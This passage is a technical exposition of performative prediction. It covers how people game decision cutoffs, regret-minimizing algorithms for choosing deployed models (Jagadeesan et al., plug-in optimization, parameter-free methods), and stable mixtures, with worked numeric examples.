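The largest body of evidence on how people actually respond to cutoffs comes from tax records. A tax notch is an income level at which the total tax bill jumps, so people just above it would take home more by earning less. Kleven and Waseem (2013) point out in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* that the range just above a notch would be empty if everyone optimized without friction. In Pakistan, they found large, sharp bunching on the low-tax side of the notches, but they also found that most taxpayers in that range didn't respond to the incentive.

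Neither model fully fits this pattern. The standard model correctly predicts the spike but wrongly predicts an empty gap. Noisy response fills the gap, but a σ large enough to do so would also blur the spike. A mixture of near-perfect responders and people who don't react fits better, and it is close to the population that has no stable cutoff under Proposition 2. By Propositions 6 and 7, a little noise among those who do respond would restore one. A later model, *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (2024), similarly replaces the clean spike and gap with a sharp peak that has some spread around it, and a range above the notch that is thinned out but not empty.

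The reason people don't react also matters, because it affects which people don't react. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) builds on prospect theory, the psychological account of choice in which people judge outcomes against a personal reference point, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and give small probabilities too much weight. Applicants who feel far from acceptance give up, and a lender that expected them to game the rule has set its cutoff too high. Others are so afraid of rejection that they do more than a rational person would. If they spend more than acceptance is worth, they violate the expenditure constraint, and the standard model is no longer guaranteed to give the strictest cutoff.

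Lv and colleagues tested classifiers on six datasets with simulated applicants. Classifiers trained for rational applicants lost between 5.5 and 8.4 percentage points of accuracy when the applicants had these biases. Classifiers trained with the prospect-theory model did 9 to 13 points better on the biased applicants, though on three of the datasets they did slightly worse on rational ones. Since the simulated biases came from the same family of theories as the model, the experiment shows how much a wrong assumption can reduce accuracy, but not which assumption is right. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* reports that no model of partly informed people has become standard. The prospect-theory model also has four behavioral parameters, while noisy response has one. Lv and colleagues fit the four parameters to records of people's features before and after they respond, which a lender usually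 gets only by putting a rule into use.

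## Finding a good model while people react to it

The operator of a traffic app can't predict how drivers will react to a model, so it has to try models out on them. The models it tries along the way can do a lot of damage, even if it eventually finds an excellent one.

Jagadeesan and colleagues measure the damage by performative regret, the total excess performative risk of the deployed models over that of the performative optimum. If a learner (whoever chooses the models) deploys θ₁ to θ_T in turn, then

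Reg(T) = Σₜ [PR(θₜ) − PR(θ_PO)],

where θ_PO is the performative optimum. If the learner makes random choices, the definition averages over them. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average risk per deployment approaches the best possible. Retraining generally fails at this. The recommender that settles at a promotion level of 1.25 has a risk of −0.781 when −0.833 is possible, so its regret rises by 0.052 every round for as long as it stays there.

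Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The only way to learn about a machine is to play it, and every play on a bad one costs money. A bandit algorithm is a rule that uses the payouts so far to choose the next machine. When the "machines" are models with continuous parameters, there are infinitely many, so the learner has to assume that similar models have similar risks.

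A model's parameters affect its performative risk in two ways, by changing the predictions and by changing the data. Let L_θ bound how fast the loss changes with the parameters when the data stay fixed, and let L_z bound how fast it changes with the data when the model stays fixed. Then

|PR(θ′) − PR(θ)| ≤ (L_θ + L_zε)‖θ − θ′‖.

An ordinary bandit algorithm can work from this bound alone.

### Scoring models without deploying them

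Unlike the gambler, who sees only the payout from each pull, a learner who deploys θ gets samples from D(θ) and can compute the loss of any other model θ′ on those samples. Jagadeesan and colleagues call this performative feedback. If nobody reacted to models, the learner could evaluate every model from one deployment with enough samples.

When people do react, the score of θ′ on these samples estimates DPR(θ, θ′), not PR(θ′). The two differ only in the data. By the definition of sensitivity, one can turn D(θ) into D(θ′) by moving the data an average distance of at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. Moving a data point changes the loss of θ′ by at most L_z times the distance moved. So

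|PR(θ′) − DPR(θ, θ′)| ≤ L_zε‖θ − θ′‖.

L_θ no longer appears, because the learner can calculate how the loss changes with the model and only has to guess how the data will shift.

This makes a big difference when the loss depends strongly on the model and people react weakly. In a made-up case with one parameter between 0 and 1, losses between 0 and 1, L_θ = 2 and L_zε = 0.1, the learner deploys θ = 0.2 and measures a risk of 0.30. On the same data, the model θ = 0.7 has a loss of 0.60. Under the ordinary bound, PR(0.7) is 0.30 ± 1.05, which is useless because every loss is between 0 and 1. Under the new bound, it is 0.60 ± 0.05. Even the low end, 0.55, is worse than the 0.30 the learner already has, so it can discard θ = 0.7 without deploying it.

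Undeployed models can also help the learner rule out more of the others. If the model 0.3 has a loss of 0.25 on the same data, its performative risk is at most 0.26, so the learner can discard any model whose risk must be higher than 0.26.

The saving is larger still if the learner wants to know the risk of every model to within 0.01. Ignoring sampling error, it needs to deploy 5 evenly spaced models with the new bound and 105 with the ordinary one, or 21 times as many. With more parameters, the ratio is roughly 21 to the power of the number of parameters, so it is about 9,000 with three.

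### Eliminating models in phases

The algorithm in the 2022 paper keeps a set of active models, which are the ones that could still be optimal, and shrinks it in phases. Each phase goes as follows:

1. Set an error tolerance γ, which is 1 in the first phase and halves every time after that.
2. Choose a net, the smallest set of models such that every active model is within γ/(L_zε) of one of them.
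3. Pick a model from the net at random and deploy it for long enough that its samples estimate the loss of every model to within γ.
4. Update the bounds on every active model. Discard any model whose lower bound exceeds the best upper bound by more than 2γ, which allows for sampling error.
5. Drop a model from the net if no active models remain within its radius. Return to step 3 until the net is empty.

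The radius in step 2 keeps the uncertainty about the shift in the data to at most γ, the same as the sampling error. The learner sometimes deploys a model it has already ruled out, if the net uses that model to represent a neighborhood where other models are still active. With high probability, every model still active at the end of a phase has risk within 8γ of the optimum.

In the made-up case, each of the first five phases needs only one model, because a single model in the middle covers the whole range until γ falls below 0.05. But the learner may have to keep each model in place for a long time. Suppose it can update its model weekly for ten years. In the sixth phase, where γ is 1/32, the algorithm's formula requires at least 58 weeks per model if the learner gets 1,000 samples a week, but possibly just one week if it gets 100,000. The formula comes from a worst-case proof and probably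 overestimates the time needed. Even so, the algorithm looks better suited to a traffic app than to a small lender.

### How fast regret grows

Theorem 3 gives the algorithm's regret. Leaving out logarithms, the number of samples per step and the complexity of the model class, it is at most proportional to

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (L_zε)^(d/(d+2)).

The natural comparison is the zooming algorithm, a bandit method that Robert Kleinberg, Aleksandrs Slivkins and Eli Upfal published in 2008. Its regret is at most proportional to

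T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (L_θ + L_zε)^(d/(d+2)).

Here d is the zooming dimension, which measures how many models are nearly optimal. As s shrinks, the number of balls of radius s needed to cover all models whose excess risk is at most a fixed multiple of s grows like (1/s)^d. If risk rises linearly in every direction from the optimum, a fixed number of balls is always enough, and d = 0. If risk is shaped like a smooth bowl, more models are nearly optimal, and d is half the number of parameters. At worst, d equals the number of parameters. Theorem 3 uses a version that counts only the models that aren't eliminated before the learner can deploy them, which can make d smaller.

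With d = 1 and the numbers from the made-up case, replacing L_θ + L_zε with L_zε cuts the T^(2/3) term by 64%. The algorithm also works when L_θ is infinite, as it is when a tiny change in a cutoff can flip a decision. However, the power of T is the same in both formulas unless d falls. When d is 8, the guaranteed average regret shrinks like T^(−1/10), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many deployments. The √T term dominates only when ε is close to zero, and then halving the average takes four times as many deployments. So performative feedback helps most when people react weakly, and optimizing a model with many parameters can still be very slow when people react strongly.

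Knowing the form of the reaction helps more. In a location family, deploying θ shifts everyone's data by Mθ, where M is an unknown matrix. People who game a linear score at a quadratic cost behave this way. The learner estimates M from the data so far, finds the matrices that are still plausible, and deploys the model with the lowest risk under the most favorable of them. Theorem 4 shows that regret then grows like √T, up to logarithms, times a polynomial in the numbers of parameters and features. The proof assumes that the learner knows the distribution of the data before anyone reacted, but it doesn't require the performative risk to be convex.

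The recommender example shows why this is so much faster. Suppose the recommender's operator knows that taste is 1 + mθ but doesn't know m. The operator can deploy θ = 1, observe a taste of 1.2, and infer that m = 0.2, then calculate the optimum, 1.667, without trying another promotion level. Noisy data would require more samples, but not a search over every promotion level.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback*, also avoid the exponential dependence on dimension. They write the objective as a function of the data distribution instead of the model, which makes it convex under their conditions. The learner then searches for a good distribution and for a model that produces it.

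### Why noise helps the learner

The bound on PR(θ′) assumes that the loss changes gradually with the data. A loss that counts mistakes violates this assumption, since an applicant who moves from just below a cutoff to just above it can turn a correct decision into an error. But Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that their algorithm also works if the loss is bounded and D(θ) changes gradually in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

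The noisy response model from the 2021 paper meets this condition. People in that model respond to θ + η, where η follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Changing θ to θ′ only shifts the center of the bell curve, and two such curves differ in total variation by at most ‖θ − θ′‖/(σ√(2π)). Whatever people then do with the rule they perceive, their responses can't differ by more than their perceptions do. For a loss between 0 and 1, it follows that

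|PR(θ′) − DPR(θ, θ′)| ≤ 0.4‖θ − θ′‖/σ, approximately.

With σ = 0.3, for example, data from one cutoff determine the error rate at a cutoff 0.1 away to within 0.13. No such bound holds in the standard model, because applicants bunch at the cutoff and nearly all of those applicants move with it when it rises even slightly.

The derivation doesn't assume that people respond optimally to the rule they perceive, so a lender could rely on it even if its cost function were wrong. A shared bias in perception doesn't matter either, because it shifts both bell curves equally. The derivation would fail if a sizable group knew the cutoff exactly and landed on it, like the Pakistani taxpayers who bunched at notches. If σ is small, the bound is too loose to be very useful.

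### What the learner has to know

The algorithm needs a value for L_zε, but the learner usually cannot know ε in advance. In the made-up example, if the true L_zε were 1 instead of 0.1, the risk of model 0.7 could be as low as 0.10, and the learner might discard the optimum by discarding that model. A learner who chooses a high value to be safe has to deploy many more models.

*Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement. The method divides the parameter space into cells and keeps splitting the most promising ones. For a new cell, the learner scores the cell's models on data from the larger cell that contained it and deploys the one with the lowest loss. Because the learner only compares models, it needs neither ε nor L_z. The guarantee covers the final model, not the regret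 along the way.

Park and colleagues also tested the method on two problems with two parameters and many local optima. With ten samples per deployment, their method took under 3 seconds on each, while the 2022 algorithm took 73,112 seconds on one and 3,999 on the other. Their method also had lower total regret, but that comparison may be unfair. They say they set both ε and L_z to the steepest slope of a test function, but the loss in these problems rises one for one with the data, so L_z is 1. If they ran the 2022 algorithm that way, its bounds were much wider than necessary.

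The learner uses the same samples to score every model, and a more flexible class is more likely to contain a bad model that scores well by luck. The regret bound accounts for this with a term called the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the losses of models in the class can match random coin flips. For a very flexible class, this term can make the bound worse than the ordinary bandit bound. Park and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee contains the same term.

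Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, get a faster rate by assuming a form for the distribution map, which may be wrong. The learner deploys randomly chosen models, fits the assumed map to the results, and computes the optimum as if the fitted map were true. The excess risk is at most twice the sum of two errors: one from the wrong assumption, which more data doesn't reduce, and one from limited data, which shrinks like 1/√n with n samples.

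In one of their examples, the learner predicts a coin flip whose chance of heads depends on the prediction θ. Suppose the true chance is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.3θ², but the learner assumes a straight line, 0.5 + bθ. With plenty of data, the learner estimates b = 0.325 and an optimum of 0.964. The true optimum is 1, but the mistake adds only 0.017 to the squared error, well below the theorem's upper bound of 0.15. So a wrong model of the response can be good enough, which is encouraging for noisy response too. But each of the n samples is collected under a separately chosen prediction rule, so the 1/√n error rate is less useful to a lender who can change its rule only a few times a year.

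All these methods assume that D(θ) stays the same over time. Traffic also changes with the seasons and with road construction, and the 2022 algorithm never returns to a model it has discarded. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data as a mixture in which a share α comes from an outside source that drifts and the rest comes from D(θ). They measure regret against a moving optimum. When the performative risk is convex at every step, an algorithm that estimates its slope from small perturbations has regret that depends on √T and on the total distance the optimum moves. Outside influences can also make retraining safer. If they always supply half the data, retraining tolerates twice the sensitivity it otherwise would, though its target still moves.

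A more basic problem is that regret, like performative risk, counts only the learner's losses. If a traffic app's loss is forecast error, a model that reliably causes the jams it predicts scores well. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the harm exploration can do to people an important limitation and suggest restricting the search to models that are safe to try. Discarding bad models without deploying them spares people some harm, at least when the models that are bad for the learner are also bad for them. Plug-in optimization lacks this protection because it deploys models at random while collecting data.

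### Settling for stability

A learner who doesn't want to explore can aim for stability instead, but a single stable model may not exist. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give an example where the learner predicts an outcome with a number θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. The outcome is 1 if θ is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If θ starts at 0, the outcome is 1, so retraining moves θ to 1. The outcome is then 0, so retraining moves θ back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. Every prediction has the maximum possible loss of 1.

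If the learner instead fits all past data, not just the latest, its predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. Outcomes keep alternating, so no single model is stable. But if the learner picks one of its past models at random each time, about half of the outcomes are 1 and half are 0. The best fixed prediction is then 1/2, which is roughly what the learner already predicts. Farina and Perdomo call this a stable mixture, meaning that no single model would do better on the data the mixture produces. Its loss approaches 0.25, the lowest performative risk possible in this example.

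They prove that this works for any distribution map, however abruptly people react. The learner can use any deterministic "no-regret" algorithm, provided that the loss is bounded. No-regret refers to ordinary regret, which compares the learner's total loss with that of the best single model on the same data:

Σₜ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σₜ ℓ(zₜ; θ).

Standard algorithms such as online gradient descent keep the average ordinary regret close to zero for convex losses, even if an adversary picks each zₜ after seeing θₜ, so the guarantee also holds when people react to the model. Since each zₜ is a random draw from D(θₜ), the gaps between observed and expected losses average out to zero. A random choice among the deployed models is therefore stable up to the average ordinary regret.

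Unlike performative regret, ordinary regret ignores the fact that a different model would have produced different data. If the recommender keeps its promotion level at 1.25 for 100 rounds, its ordinary regret is zero and its performative regret is 5.2. If it stays at the optimum, 1.667, its performative regret is zero but its ordinary regret is 5.6, because a level of 1.333 looks better on the data it has collected. A no-regret algorithm would move it back toward 1.25.

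Randomizing also avoids a computational barrier. When the sensitivity ε is below μ/β, retraining finds a stable model quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that just above this threshold, finding even an approximately stable single model is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, for which no efficient method is known. The result holds even with a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model.

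Finding a stable mixture may still require many deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy only a few dozen models a year. For convex losses, they reduce the number of deployments to roughly the number of parameters times log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed error, and prove that no method can do much better when δ is small. If ε is at most μ/β, the learner can average the parameters of the mixture's models to get a single stable model.

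Whether a stable model is good enough depends on how strongly people react. For losses that curve upward, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound of 2L_zε/μ on the distance between a stable model and the optimum. If the recommender's promotion level can't exceed 2, the bound is 0.8 and the actual distance is 0.417. A learner can also check that a model is stable using only the data the model produces, whereas confirming that it is optimal requires ruling out every alternative. But when reactions are strong, the stable model can, in the worst case, have the highest performative risk of any model.
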